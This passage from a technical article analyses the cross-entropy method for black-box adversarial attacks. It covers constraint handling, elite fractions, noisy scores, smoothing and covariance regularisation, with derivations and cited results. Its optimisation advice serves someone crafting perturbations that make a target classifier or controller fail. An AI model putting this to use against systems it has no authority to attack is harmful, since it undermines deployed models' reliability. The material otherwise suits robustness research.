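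They got worse results from the constant penalty, which subtracts the same H from every forbidden candidate. They explain that nearly all candidates can fall outside the allowed region. If all of them do, subtracting H from every score leaves their ranking unchanged, so the elite set is the same as it would be without any limit.

Kroese and colleagues compared rejection and proportional penalties on one constrained problem in ten variables. The two minima, −47.76109081 and −47.76109086, are practically equal, although they say the penalty worked even better with suitable smoothing. The comparison also omits the number of queries, the measure of efficiency that matters most to an attacker. *Using Evolution Strategy with Meta-models for Well Placement Optimization* (2010) points out that penalising forbidden candidates requires evaluating all of them. An attacker could save those queries by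 ranking every forbidden candidate below the permitted ones, with the smallest excess first.

Clipping sets every entry above r to r and every entry below −r to −r, which gives the nearest point that satisfies an L∞ limit. Qiu and colleagues clipped at 0.05 and list a standard Gaussian as their starting distribution. If this listing is literal, about 96 per cent of the entries in a first candidate would be clipped to ±0.05, making it nearly a random pattern of plus and minus signs. For an L2 limit, the nearest permitted point to an oversized x is rx/‖x‖. Rescaling to the limit applies the same formula to short candidates too, which lengthens them. This is sensible if the strongest perturbation always has the full length, as it does for the convex score in Russo's experiment.

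### Fitting to raw or corrected candidates

After clipping or rescaling, the attacker has both the raw draw and the corrected perturbation sent to the target for each elite candidate. The attacker can fit the Gaussian to either version, but the results are very different.

Fitting to corrected candidates shrinks the Gaussian even without selection. If an entry has mean 0 and standard deviation r, clipping at ±r reduces its variance to 52 per cent of its original value. Clipping also piles values up at the limit, which a Gaussian cannot reproduce. Under an L2 limit, averaging also pulls the mean inward. Five corrected candidates of length r in 1,004 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their mean has a length of only about r/√5 = 0.45r. *Analysis of the (μ/μI, λ)-σ-Self-Adaptation Evolution Strategy with Repair by Projection* (2018) describes the same effect for a cone-shaped limit, where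 a search that keeps one candidate moves along the boundary, while a search that averages several candidates moves into the interior.

If the attacker fits the distribution to raw candidates, the mean can drift far outside the limit. Suppose the best value of an entry is the limit itself, r = 1. All raw values above 1 clip to 1 and score the same, so nothing stops the mean from reaching 5. With a standard deviation of 1, only about three draws in 100,000 then fall below 1. If changes in other entries later make a smaller value best, the search will hardly ever test one.

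*The CMA Evolution Strategy* recommends against using corrected points in the update, because correction can badly violate the assumptions CMA-ES makes about the distribution of its points. Its alternative combines two of the methods above. The attacker would query the target on the corrected candidate, subtract from the score a penalty for the distance between the raw and corrected versions, and fit the Gaussian to the raw candidates. Raw values of 1.5 and 3 then no longer tie, since 1.5 has the smaller penalty, and the drift stops. The well-placement paper gives a related reason to avoid corrected points, which may not follow the covariance that the search has already learned. Both warnings concern CMA-ES, but the elite covariance in the cross-entropy method depends just as directly on the points used in the fit. Fitting to corrected points does have the advantage of shrinking an over-wide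 Gaussian to the scale of the limit.

If the attacker rescales candidates before scoring them but fits the Gaussian to the raw samples, x and 2x receive the same score. Selection then depends only on direction, and the overall scale of the Gaussian can drift. A stopping threshold on the covariance therefore has little meaning unless the attacker measures the spread relative to the length of the mean.

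Russo describes rescaling the random draws in his comparison but gives no rule for keeping the cross-entropy candidates within the limits. A rule was necessary because the recorded control signal consisted of 200 standard Gaussian numbers, and a first candidate's change to it would be about as large as the signal itself. If the limit were a tenth of the signal's size, the change would be about ten times too large.

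### The elite fraction

A small elite fraction ρ keeps only very good candidates, but it leaves few of them to average. The selection intensity i(ρ) measures the first effect. It is the average of the top fraction ρ of a standard normal distribution:

i(ρ) = φ(z)/ρ,

where φ is the standard normal density and z is the value that a draw exceeds with probability ρ. It equals 0.80 for ρ = 0.5, 1.40 for 0.2, 1.76 for 0.1 and 2.67 for 0.01.

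A linear score shows how the two effects combine. The derivation below and the figures based on it are an original calculation, not a published result. Let S(x) = a·x, where the vector a is the slope, and draw N candidates from a standard Gaussian in k dimensions. Split each candidate into one component along a and k − 1 components at right angles to it. The score depends only on the first, so the elite candidates average about i(ρ) along the slope. Selection has no effect on the other components. Each averages N_e independent standard normal numbers and so has variance 1/N_e, and together they give the elite mean a squared sideways length of about (k − 1)/N_e. The cosine of the angle between the elite mean and the slope, or alignment, is therefore approximately

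i/√(i² + (k − 1)/N_e).

An alignment of 1 means the mean moves straight up the slope, and 0 means it moves at right angles to the slope. Under an L2 limit, an attacker who rescales the elite mean to the limit gets a share of the best possible score equal to the alignment. Without a limit, sideways movement would not lower a linear score, and only i would matter.

With k = 1,004 and N = 50, keeping five candidates gives 1.76/√(3.1 + 200.6) = 0.12, and keeping 14 gives 1.20/√(1.4 + 71.6) = 0.14. The 14 candidates are worse on average, but averaging them cancels more of their random sideways movement.

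For fixed N, the best elite fraction ρ maximises the squared alignment q/(1 + q), where q = i²N_e/(k − 1) = Nφ(z)²/(ρ(k − 1)). The attacker should therefore maximise φ(z)²/ρ, whatever the values of N and k. Setting the derivative to zero gives i = 2z, which means the average elite candidate lies twice as far up the slope as the elite threshold. The solution is z = 0.612, i = 1.224 and ρ = 0.270.

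The same equation, i = 2z, applies to the (1+1) evolution strategy, which changes a single solution at random and keeps the change if it helps. *The Quantum Sphere* (2026) reports that this strategy progresses fastest on a bowl-shaped function in many dimensions at a normalised step of 1.2240, where 27.03 per cent of steps succeed. Differentiating the published progress formula gives the equation, with the normalised step replacing i and the success rate replacing ρ. For searches that average several candidates, *Mutation Strength Adaptation of the (μ/μI, λ)-ES for Large Population Sizes* (2024) gives a progress coefficient that, in large populations, also depends only on the fraction kept.

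The peak is flat when N is small, and a second column shows how little the fraction matters to the alignment when N is 100 times the dimension:

| ρ | i(ρ) | Alignment, N = 50 | Alignment, N = 100,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 0.28 | 1.20 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | less than one candidate | 0.94 |

### Published settings

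De Boer and colleagues typically set ρ between 0.01 and 0.1. They suggest about 0.01 for problems with at least 100 variables and about ln(n)/n for smaller ones, where n is the number of variables. They also insist that N be a multiple of the number of parameters the attacker has to estimate, 5 to 10 times that number for one class of problems. Kroese and colleagues use N = 100n and keep 10 candidates for problems with fewer than 50 variables and 20 for those with 50 to 100, which makes ρ as small as 0.002.

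These recommendations assume that many candidates can be scored. With 100 candidates per dimension, a small elite fraction is the better choice, because the elite mean points almost straight up the slope even at ρ = 0.01 and the search moves more than twice as far per iteration as at ρ = 0.27. For k = 1,004, however, N = 100k means 100,400 queries in one iteration, four times as many as Russo's whole run could use. Russo used 50 candidates per iteration, about one for every 20 dimensions. With so few candidates, a larger fraction gives a somewhat better direction and slows the loss of variance under selection. The improvement in alignment, from 0.12 to 0.14, is small compared with what more candidates would bring. Reaching an alignment of 0.5 takes about 830 candidates at ρ = 0.27, 1,090 at 0.1 and 4,700 at 0.01.

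Attacks on images face the same shortage. Qiu and colleagues gave CMA-ES 25 candidates per iteration. They searched over 32 × 32 × 3 patterns and enlarged each to 224 × 224 pixels by repeating every number in a 7 × 7 block, which cut k from 150,528 to 3,072. For a cross-entropy search with that k, the formula gives a best first-step alignment of 0.06 with 25 candidates and 0.25 with the 500 that Zarzecki and Arabas allowed.

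The elite fraction of 0.27 applies to the first step when the score is linear and candidates are drawn from a Gaussian with equal variances, so it isn't a universal recommendation. If only 2 per cent of candidates affect the target, a fraction of 0.27 would fill the elite set mostly with candidates that have no effect. With a large fraction, candidates from a lower peak also stay in the elite set for longer.

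De Boer and colleagues describe a version that adjusts N at each iteration. The attacker fixes N_e, starts each iteration with n candidates and adds more, one at a time, until either the best score or the elite threshold improves on the previous iteration, up to a maximum such as 20n. They found this typically made the search up to twice as fast. With n = 1,004 variables, an iteration would still take between 1,004 and 20,080 queries.

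### Noisy scores

Repeated queries on one candidate may return different scores, because the simulator contains random events or the target's answers are random. *You Only Query Once* (2021), which uses CMA-ES to find one perturbation that works on many images, scores each candidate on a small batch of images, so the score depends on the batch. The paper attributes CMA-ES's tolerance of this variation to its use of ranks. An extreme score can take one place in the elite set, but it can't dominate the mean as it could if candidates were weighted by score. A lucky candidate can still displace a better one. Scoring all the candidates in an iteration on the same images, or with the same random seed, helps because any noise they share leaves their order unchanged.

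The attacker may also query each candidate m times and average the scores, but under the linear model above this is usually a poor use of queries while the search is running. Let the variance of the noise in a single query be s times the variance of the true scores. For a fixed elite fraction and a total of Q queries per iteration, the alignment is roughly proportional to √(Q/(m + s)) when it is small, so m = 1 is best at every noise level. With Q = 200, k = 1,004 and s = 1, scoring 200 different candidates once gives an alignment of about 0.20, while scoring 50 candidates four times gives 0.13. Extra candidates average out the noise as repeated queries do, and they also explore new directions.

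If the attacker averages scores over repeated queries, the ranking of candidates can depend on the scale of the score. Suppose two queries on candidate A both give the correct class 50 per cent, while two on candidate B give it 98 and 10 per cent. A is better by average probability (50 against 54 per cent), but B is better by average negative log-probability (1.16 against 0.69). The attacker should average the quantity that represents the goal, for example the share of runs that end in failure.

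It is worth re-evaluating a candidate the attacker intends to keep, because noise tends to make the winner's recorded score too high. If 50 scores are pure noise, the best of them is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean.

### Carrying elites over

In the basic method, each elite set comes only from new draws, so the elite threshold can fall from one iteration to the next. Adding the old elite candidates to the new pool prevents this, because the N_e-th best of the enlarged pool can't be worse than the N_e-th best of the old set. If the score is free of noise, this requires no extra queries, which is useful when scoring is slow. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020) attributes this slowness to the large total number of samples in the standard method.

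The derivation of the update assumes that the whole pool is sampled from the current Gaussian, but the old candidates came from an earlier one. If no new candidate scores better than the old ones, the attacker repeatedly fits the Gaussian to the same few points, and it closes in on them. With α = 0.5, the distance between the Gaussian's mean and the mean of those points halves each time. Carrying over only one or two candidates reduces this risk, though the threshold can then fall again.

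Noise makes carrying candidates over riskier, because a candidate with a lucky score can stay in the elite indefinitely. The attacker can guard against this by querying the carried candidates again in every iteration, which adds five queries to the 50 at Russo's settings. Querying them again is also necessary when the batch of images or the penalty weight changes between iterations, because the old scores can't be compared with the new ones.

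## Smoothing and premature convergence

When the best candidates all lie on one side of the mean, fitting the Gaussian to them moves it in the right direction but also makes it narrower. Each step is then shorter than the last, and the search can stall even though moving further in the same direction would still raise the score. The attacker can delay or prevent this by smoothing the update or by measuring the spread of the best candidates around a point other than their own mean.

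### How far the mean can travel on a slope

Suppose the score rises steadily in one direction, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the search distribution along that direction. With a very large N, the elite set consists of all candidates above μ + zσ, where z = 1.28 for ρ = 0.1. The elite mean is μ + iσ, where i is the selection intensity, here 1.755. The elite variance is vσ², with

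v = 1 + zi − i² = 0.169.

Without smoothing, each iteration multiplies the variance by 0.169 and the standard deviation by √v = 0.411. The mean moves iσ₀ in the first iteration, 0.411iσ₀ in the second, 0.169iσ₀ in the third, and so on. The total is a geometric series:

iσ₀(1 + √v + v + …) = iσ₀/(1 − √v) = 2.98σ₀.

The mean can therefore never travel more than about three initial standard deviations, and it covers 93 per cent of that distance in three iterations. Drawing more candidates doesn't raise this limit, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number. With five elites out of 50 candidates, the average reach falls below 2.8 initial standard deviations, partly because of the bias from dividing by N_e.

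These iterations may not improve the best candidate. The highest of the first 1,000 draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations up the slope, which is further than the mean ever gets. The best candidates of the second and third iterations average only about 3.1 and 3.0.

This result comes from work on estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which repeatedly fit a probability distribution to their best candidates. In *An Analysis of Iterated Density Estimation and Sampling in the UMDAc Algorithm*, Grahl, Minner and Rothlauf analysed a version with a separate Gaussian for each variable, on functions that only rise or only fall. Such functions are a common model of a search still far from the optimum. In *Matching Inductive Search Bias and Problem Structure in Continuous Estimation–of–Distribution Algorithms*, Bosman and Grahl (2006) derive the same geometric series for one variable and point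 out that it holds for every rising function, straight or curved, because selection uses only the ranks. Their printed formula for the limit swaps the two factors, but with the factors as they define them it gives 2.98 at ρ = 0.1.

Bosman and Grahl also show the failure on a bowl-shaped function with its optimum at 0, which a gradient method would find easily. They drew the first candidates between −10 and −5, and the Gaussian collapsed before reaching the optimum. If those candidates were spread evenly over the interval, the slope calculation gives a final mean near −4.8 for any elite fraction from 0.1 to 0.5.

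The limit on how far the mean can travel matters most when the attacker has to start with a narrow Gaussian. Under an L2 bound of r, a starting standard deviation of r/√k gives candidates of about the maximum permitted length, so the bound lies √k standard deviations from the centre. For k = 1,004 that is 31.7 standard deviations, and a mean that can travel only three covers less than a tenth of the distance. The attacker can make up the missing length by rescaling every candidate to the bound. A very wide starting Gaussian, such as the one Kroese and colleagues recommend, also avoids the problem at first, but the problem can return if the Gaussian narrows around a poor region and then has to move.

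The calculation holds in any number of dimensions if the attacker fits the full covariance matrix, because the scores of Gaussian candidates on a linear slope are Gaussian. Fitting a separate variance to each entry, as Kroese and colleagues do, leaves out the correlations and narrows the search more slowly. If k entries contribute equally to the slope, selection multiplies each variance by 1 − 0.831/k, and the reach along the slope grows to 7.5 initial standard deviations for k = 2 and 41 for k = 10. With only five elites, though, the bias from dividing by N_e limits the reach to about 16, whatever the number of entries. These figures for separate variances, like those for smoothing below, are an original calculation and not a published result.

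### Smoothing standard deviations or variances

Kroese and colleagues give two reasons for smoothing. It steadies the parameters, and in discrete problems it keeps a probability from reaching 0 or 1 too early, after which it could never change. In the coin-flip example of De Boer and colleagues, which has no smoothing, four of the ten probabilities were exactly 0 or 1 after the first round of 50 candidates. All four were right, but later rounds could not have corrected a wrong one.

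For a Gaussian on a slope, the effect depends on whether the attacker smooths standard deviations or variances. Kroese and colleagues smooth standard deviations in their basic method. If the mean has the same smoothing factor, it moves αiσ per iteration, and σ is multiplied by 1 − α(1 − √v). The total distance is

αiσ₀/(α(1 − √v)) = iσ₀/(1 − √v).

The smoothing factor cancels. The steps are shorter and there are more of them, but the mean still stops after 2.98 initial standard deviations.

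Russo smooths the covariance matrix, and therefore variances. The standard deviation is then multiplied by s = √(1 − α(1 − v)), and the total distance is

αiσ₀/(1 − s) = iσ₀(1 + s)/(1 − v).

At Russo's α = 0.5, the reach is 3.73 initial standard deviations. As α approaches zero, s approaches 1 and the reach approaches 4.22, so even extremely heavy smoothing increases the original distance by less than half. The calculation omits the regulariser λ, which keeps the variance from falling to zero.

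| ρ | Variance factor v | Reach, no smoothing | Reach, variances smoothed, α = 0.5 | Reach as α approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 2.01 | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| 0.27 | 0.25 | 2.45 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 2.98 | 3.73 | 4.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 3.87 | 5.14 | 5.90 |

A small elite fraction narrows the Gaussian faster but also moves the mean further in each iteration, and the second effect is larger. This advantage requires enough candidates to fill a small elite set.

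The attacker can extend the reach much more by smoothing the standard deviation more heavily than the mean. With smoothing factors α for the mean and β for the standard deviation, the reach is 2.98α/β, which is 11.9 when α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Kroese and colleagues suggest a factor of about 0.2 for the standard deviations in the constrained problem where their penalty method did better than rejection. They don't relate this to reach, and the problem isn't a simple slope, so their suggestion only weakly supports the calculation.

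Smoothing also reduces the random sideways movement that comes from averaging too few elites. While the spread stays roughly constant, halving α halves the squared sideways error for a given distance travelled up the slope. Doubling both N and N_e has the same effect. Either change doubles the queries needed to cover that distance, so an attacker has no strong reason to prefer one for this purpose.

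### Dynamic smoothing

With a fixed factor, σ shrinks by a constant proportion in each iteration, which is exponential decay. Kroese and colleagues found that this often made the search settle too soon. They therefore keep a fixed α for the mean and let the factor for the spread fall with the iteration number t:

βₜ = β − β(1 − 1/t)^q.

They suggest β between 0.8 and 0.99 and q between 5 and 10, although in their own tests they used β = 0.7, with q = 5 for problems of fewer than 50 variables. With β = 0.7 and q = 5, the factor is 0.70 at t = 1, 0.29 at t = 10 and 0.034 at t = 100. The Gaussian therefore narrows almost as fast in the first iterations as it would under fixed smoothing, and hardly changes in later ones.

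For large t, (1 − 1/t)^q is close to 1 − q/t, so βₜ is close to βq/t, or 3.5/t here. On a slope with ρ = 0.1, each iteration then multiplies the standard deviation by about

1 − 3.5 × 0.589/t = 1 − 2.06/t.

Multiplying these factors together gives a standard deviation that falls roughly as t^(−2.06). After 100 iterations, it is about 0.0004 of its starting value. Fixed smoothing with α = 0.8 reaches the same level in 13 iterations.

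The total distance the mean can travel can still be limited under polynomial decay, because the steps are proportional to σ and a sum of terms that fall as t^(−p) is finite when p is greater than 1. With α = 0.8 for the mean, dynamic smoothing at these settings lets the mean move about 4.3 initial standard deviations, slightly farther than Russo's rule does. The limit disappears if βq is below about 1.7, but the suggested ranges give values of βq from 4 to 9.9.

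Premature convergence is less of a risk with separate variances, because selection narrows each entry's distribution more slowly. When ten entries contribute equally and ρ = 0.01, as in the ten-variable tests below, the exponent falls from above 2 to about 0.16 in very large samples, and the mean can move any distance.

The program printed by Kroese and colleagues also differs from their description by applying βₜ to the standard deviation instead of the variance. The calculation here follows the program. Applying βₜ to the variance would lower the exponent for σ from 2.06 to about 1.45, which is still too high for unlimited travel with a full covariance matrix.

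### Tests on two functions

Kroese and colleagues compared fixed and dynamic smoothing on ten-variable functions with known solutions. They used 1,000 candidates per iteration, 10 elites and α = 0.8. Lower values are better in these tests, and the best possible value is 0.

Fixed smoothing was enough for the trigonometric function, a bowl with ripples that create many local minima. The search stopped after 23 iterations, or 23,000 queries, when every standard deviation had fallen below 0.00001. The solution was accurate to at least five digits, and repeated runs found it consistently. A Gaussian without correlations suits this function well because it is a sum of ten terms with one variable each, so the best value of one variable doesn't depend on the others.

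The Rosenbrock function links neighbouring variables:

S(x) = ∑ [100(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ²)² + (xᵢ − 1)²], summed over i from 1 to 9.

The large first term creates a curved valley in which each variable is the square of the one before it. The second term slopes gently along the valley towards the solution, where every variable is 1. With fixed smoothing, the search had stalled at a value of 7.5 by iteration 29, and repeated runs stalled at other poor values.

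The final mean begins 0.53, 0.28, 0.08, with each number close to the square of the previous one. Nearly all of the remaining 7.5 comes from the second term. The search had therefore found the floor of the valley, but the Gaussian had become too narrow to move along it.

With dynamic smoothing, the search got through the valley. After 1,000 iterations the value at the mean was 0.014, and Kroese and colleagues report that repeated runs consistently found the solution. The variables converged in order, so at iteration 300 the first was at 0.98, the sixth at 0.54 and the tenth still near 0.

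The dynamic search used a million queries, while the failed fixed search used 29,000. Its best candidate still scored 16.3 at iteration 100 and didn't beat the fixed search's 7.5 until some point between iterations 100 and 200. An attacker limited to 100,000 queries would have done better with fixed smoothing, even though it can't solve the problem. Kroese and colleagues advise trying fixed smoothing first because it is usually much faster.

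Most of the benefit can come early in a long run. Another of their tests, which fits five parameters of a chemical reaction model to 13 measurements, ran for 8,000 iterations, or four million queries at 100 candidates per variable. The minimum is 0.02299, and the search had already reached 0.02311 after 500 iterations. The remaining 7,500 improved the fit by about half a per cent, which would rarely matter to an attacker who only needs the target to fail.

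These tests provide little evidence about attacks with thousands of variables. With the same settings, 1,000 iterations at k = 1,004 would take about 100 million queries.

### Measuring spread from the old mean

The plain fit narrows on a slope because it measures deviations from the elite mean, which has already moved to where the good candidates are. CMA-ES measures them from the old mean, the point around which the candidates were drawn. Applied to the cross-entropy update, this gives

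(1/N_e) ∑ (xⱼ − μₜ)(xⱼ − μₜ)ᵀ = Σ̂ₜ + (μ̂ₜ − μₜ)(μ̂ₜ − μₜ)ᵀ.

The extra term widens the Gaussian in the direction in which the mean is moving. Along a slope it adds i² to the variance factor:

v + i² = 1 + zi = 3.25 at ρ = 0.1.

The plain fit multiplies the variance by 0.17, while computing the variance around the old mean multiplies it by 3.25. In the second case, the standard deviation grows by a factor of 1.8 per iteration, so the distance the mean can travel is no longer bounded. This growth occurs whenever z is positive, which holds for any elite fraction below one half. Hansen's tutorial *The CMA Evolution Strategy* draws the same contrast on a linear function.

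In the worked example with two variables, the elite candidates were (3, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 1), and the old mean was (0, 0). The covariance matrix measured from the elite mean has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.33. Measuring from the old mean instead gives variances of 4.67 and a covariance of 4.33, so the eigenvalues are 9 and 0.33. This makes the Gaussian three times as long in the direction the mean moved, which is roughly towards the maximum at (4, 3), and leaves its width across that direction unchanged.

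Computing the covariance around the old mean also removes the bias from dividing by N_e, because the old mean isn't estimated from the elite candidates. If the scores were pure noise, the expected covariance would stay the same from one iteration to the next, even with five elites.

The rule in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, which blends the old distribution with the elite set before fitting a Gaussian, lies between the two. Its extra term has a weight of α(1 − α), so the variance on a slope is multiplied by

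1 − α + αv + α(1 − α)i².

At α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1 this is 1.35, compared with 0.58 for Russo's rule at the same α. The variance grows for any α below 0.73 and shrinks for larger values.

On a slope, the standard deviation can grow too much. Five iterations of computing the variance around the old mean, without smoothing, would make the standard deviation 19 times as large, and most candidates would probably exceed the size limit. The Gaussian has to narrow again when the search reaches a peak, which is slow in many dimensions. On a round bowl centred on the mean, with ρ = 0.1 and very large samples, undoing a 19-fold increase takes about 6 iterations for 10 variables and about 72 for 1,004. CMA-ES limits these changes by updating the covariance gradually and controlling the overall scale separately, so an attacker who changes only the reference point in the cross-entropy method doesn't get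 all of CMA-ES's safeguards.

### Widening the fitted Gaussian

The attacker can instead keep the plain fit and enlarge the fitted variance. According to Bosman and Grahl, Yuan and Gallagher (2005) solved some problems on which the plain fit had failed by never letting the variance fall below 1. With a fixed minimum, the mean keeps moving at a steady rate on a slope, so it can travel any distance. But once the variance reaches the minimum, the Gaussian can't narrow further around a good perturbation. The right minimum also depends on the problem's units. A variance of 1 would be far too large for pixel changes of at most 0.2.

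Bosman and Grahl adjust the widening during the run. They multiply the fitted covariance by a factor that is kept within fixed bounds. The factor grows by about 11 per cent after each iteration that improves the best score and falls by 10 per cent after each one that doesn't. With this change, their search reached the optimum of the bowl where the plain fit had failed.

The adjustment can be slow to take effect with a small elite set. At ρ = 0.1, the factor has to reach 5.9 to offset the narrowing on a slope. If it starts at 1, it needs 17 successful iterations to get there, and by then the standard deviation has fallen below a thousandth of its initial value. The search can still recover because the factor keeps growing, but it wastes many queries on nearly identical candidates.

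Widening is also counterproductive once the Gaussian is centred on a peak. Bosman and Grahl therefore check whether elite candidates in denser parts of the fitted Gaussian also have better scores. Around a peak they should, because both density and score fall with distance from the centre. On a slope the relation is weak, because scores improve on one side of the mean and worsen on the other. In an example with five variables, the rank correlation between density and score had a magnitude of 0.97 around the optimum and 0.33 on the slope. The check uses scores the attacker already has, so it needs no extra queries.

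Later work supports changing the variance but doesn't favor one rule for doing so. Bosman, Grahl and Rothlauf, in *SDR*, report that suitable scaling prevents premature convergence on slopes. Grahl, Bosman and Minner (2007), in *Convergence Phases, Variance Trajectories, and Runtime Analysis*, divide a run into three phases and find that a different variance strategy is preferable in each. They conclude that maximum likelihood variances are very probably not optimal. Bosman, Grahl and Thierens (2007), in *Adapted Maximum–Likelihood Gaussian Models for Numerical Optimization with Continuous EDAs*, compared a search of this kind with CMA-ES and found that each was better under some conditions.

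### The cost in queries

These changes require more iterations before the Gaussian is narrow enough to stop, but no additional queries within each iteration. The table gives the number of iterations needed on a slope, with ρ = 0.1 and very large samples, for the standard deviation to fall below 1 per cent of its starting value.

| Update | Reach in initial standard deviations | Iterations to 1 per cent |
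|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 2.98 | 6 |
| Standard deviations smoothed, α = 0.8 | 2.98 | 8 |
| Standard deviations smoothed, α = 0.5 | 2.98 | 14 |
| Variances smoothed, α = 0.5 | 3.73 | 18 |
| Variances smoothed, α = 0.1 | 4.13 | 107 |
| Dynamic smoothing, α = 0.8, β = 0.7, q = 5 | 4.3 | 20 |
| Mean at α = 0.8, standard deviations at 0.2 | 11.9 | 37 |
| Spread measured from the old mean | unlimited | never on a slope |

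At 50 candidates per iteration, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 when smoothing variances raises the number of queries from 900 to 5,350 but extends the reach by only about a tenth. Using separate factors for the mean and the standard deviation takes 1,850 queries and triples the reach. With only 50 candidates, the Gaussian would narrow faster than the table implies, and with hundreds of variables the elite set would also be too small to estimate the covariance in most directions.

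## Regularising the covariance in high dimension

At Russo's settings, the attacker fits a Gaussian in 1,004 dimensions to five elite candidates. Five points are too few to estimate the variation among good perturbations in so many directions. The usual remedy is to add a small constant, λ, to the fitted variances. The attacker can also fit a simpler covariance or describe the perturbation with fewer numbers.

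### Why five elites are too few

A covariance fitted to N_e elite samples has at most N_e − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, because the samples vary in at most N_e − 1 directions around their own mean. For example, five elites in 1,004 dimensions give a Gaussian with spread in four directions and no variance in the other 1,000.

The four directions receive far too much variance. Suppose the candidates come from a standard Gaussian, with variance 1 in every direction. The fitted variances of the 1,004 entries add up to about 0.8 × 1,004 = 803, where the factor 0.8 comes from dividing by N_e. All of this lies in four directions, so each has a variance of about 201 instead of 1. In general, the variance in these directions is inflated by a factor of k/N_e. Selection hardly changes this factor, because a slope in the score affects only one direction.

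The fit also contains thousands of false correlations. The correlation between two unrelated entries, when computed from five points, has a standard deviation of 0.5 and lies beyond ±0.9 about 3.7 per cent of the time. A perturbation of 1,004 numbers has 503,506 pairs of entries, so about 19,000 unrelated pairs would appear almost perfectly correlated.

Using more elites solves the problem but requires many more queries. The attacker needs at least 1,005 elites for spread in every direction, which means 10,050 queries per iteration at ρ = 0.1. Even with ten elites per dimension, or 100,400 queries, the fitted eigenvalues range from 0.47 to 1.73 when all the true ones are 1, according to a standard result on random matrices.

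Without smoothing or a regulariser, the first fit would confine the rest of the search to four directions. If these are random, the projection of any given slope onto them has only about √(4/1,004), or 6 per cent, of the slope's length. Smoothing delays this confinement by keeping part of the starting covariance. At α = 0.5, the first update leaves a variance of 0.5 in 1,000 directions and raises it to about 101 in the other four, which then account for almost half of a candidate's squared length. After ten updates, less than 0.001 of the starting variance remains, and the ten elite sets together have covered at most 40 directions.

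### What λ does

Adding λ to the diagonal of the covariance adds λ to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. With λ = 0.001, the fitted eigenvalues of 201 and 0 become 201.001 and 0.001. The regulariser therefore restores some spread in the 1,000 directions that had zero variance, but it does not correct the four inflated eigenvalues or the false correlations.

Regularising Σ also makes it invertible, which means none of its eigenvalues is zero. This matters for sampling because many programs draw candidates by computing the Cholesky factorisation Σ = LLᵀ and multiplying a vector of standard Gaussian numbers by L. Standard factorisation routines stop with an error when an eigenvalue is zero or when rounding has made it slightly negative. The Gaussian density also contains Σ⁻¹, but the search loop never evaluates that density.

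In Russo's version, the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance can't fall below λ if it starts above λ. Each update keeps a share 1 − α of the old variance and adds at least αλ, so a variance of λ can't shrink further. If a program adds λ after smoothing instead, the floor is λ/α, which is twice as high when α = 0.5.

The floor keeps the mean moving on a slope, where selection would otherwise shrink the variance to nothing. With very large elite sets and ρ = 0.1, selection multiplies the variance along the slope by v = 0.169. The variance V stops falling when

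V = (1 − α)V + α(vV + λ), so V = λ/(1 − v) = 0.0012.

The standard deviation is then 0.035, and the mean moves αiσ = 0.5 × 1.755 × 0.035 = 0.03 per iteration. Over 500 iterations, the mean travels about 18.5 initial standard deviations, compared with at most 3.7 without λ. Its speed late in the run grows with the square root of λ, so increasing λ tenfold roughly triples that speed.

With only five elites, the division by N_e becomes the main cause of shrinkage. If the scores have no effect on selection, the expected average variance V̄ over all entries settles when

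V̄ = (1 − α)V̄ + α(0.8V̄ + λ), so V̄ = 5λ = 0.005.

It gets within 10 per cent of this value in about 72 iterations, or 3,600 queries. The value doesn't depend on α. Both this figure and the drift on a slope are original calculations, not published results.

The variance averages 5λ per direction but is distributed very unevenly. The floor supplies λ in each of the 1,004 directions, a fifth of the total. Most of the rest lies in a handful of directions that recent elite sets spanned by chance. A typical candidate is about 2.2 from the mean, compared with 32 at the start, and much of that distance is along those few directions.

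λ is a variance, so the right value depends on the units of the perturbation. For Russo's starting variance of 1, λ = 0.001 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 per cent of the initial one. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, the same λ gives a standard deviation of 0.032. Even with the mean at zero, about three-quarters of the entries in every candidate would exceed the limit, however long the search ran.

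### Fitting fewer numbers

A full k × k covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has k(k + 1)/2 separate numbers to estimate. The storage figures below are for the whole matrix, at eight bytes per number. The low-rank model has ten directions and a separate variance for each entry.

| Perturbation | k | Full covariance | Storage | Diagonal | Low-rank, 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russo's recording | 1,004 | 504,510 | 8 MB | 1,004 | 11,044 |
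| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 4,720,128 | 75 MB | 3,072 | 33,792 |
| ImageNet image, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 11.3 billion | 181 GB | 150,528 | 1,655,808 |

A diagonal covariance gives each entry its own variance and sets all correlations to zero. This removes the false correlations, and five elites are enough to give every direction a nonzero variance. The variances are still noisy and still shrink by a fifth on average per unsmoothed iteration, so λ is still useful.

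The diagonal model fails when the best value of one entry depends on another. Suppose good perturbations with two entries lie in a narrow valley where both entries rise together. If each variance is 5 and the covariance is 4.99, the standard deviation is 3.2 along the valley and 0.1 across it. With a full covariance, 68 per cent of draws fall within 0.1 of the valley's centre line. Only 3.6 per cent do with a diagonal covariance that has the same variances, because its standard deviation across the valley is 2.2.

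Kroese and colleagues used a diagonal model in the search that stalled on the Rosenbrock function. The missing correlations probably contributed to the stall, but they can't fully explain it, because the same model got through the valley with dynamic smoothing. The valley is also curved, so even a full covariance would fit only a short stretch of it.

Shrinkage is a compromise between the full and diagonal fits. The attacker chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and uses

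(1 − w)Σ̂ + w·diag(Σ̂),

where diag(Σ̂) is the fitted covariance with all its off-diagonal numbers set to zero. This keeps the variances and multiplies every correlation by 1 − w. Unlike λ, it weakens the false correlations, but it weakens the real ones just as much. In the valley example, w = 0.1 raises the standard deviation across the valley from 0.1 to 0.71, and the share of draws near the centre line falls from 68 to 11 per cent. Shrinkage also provides no fixed floor, because the variance it adds shrinks along with the rest of the Gaussian.

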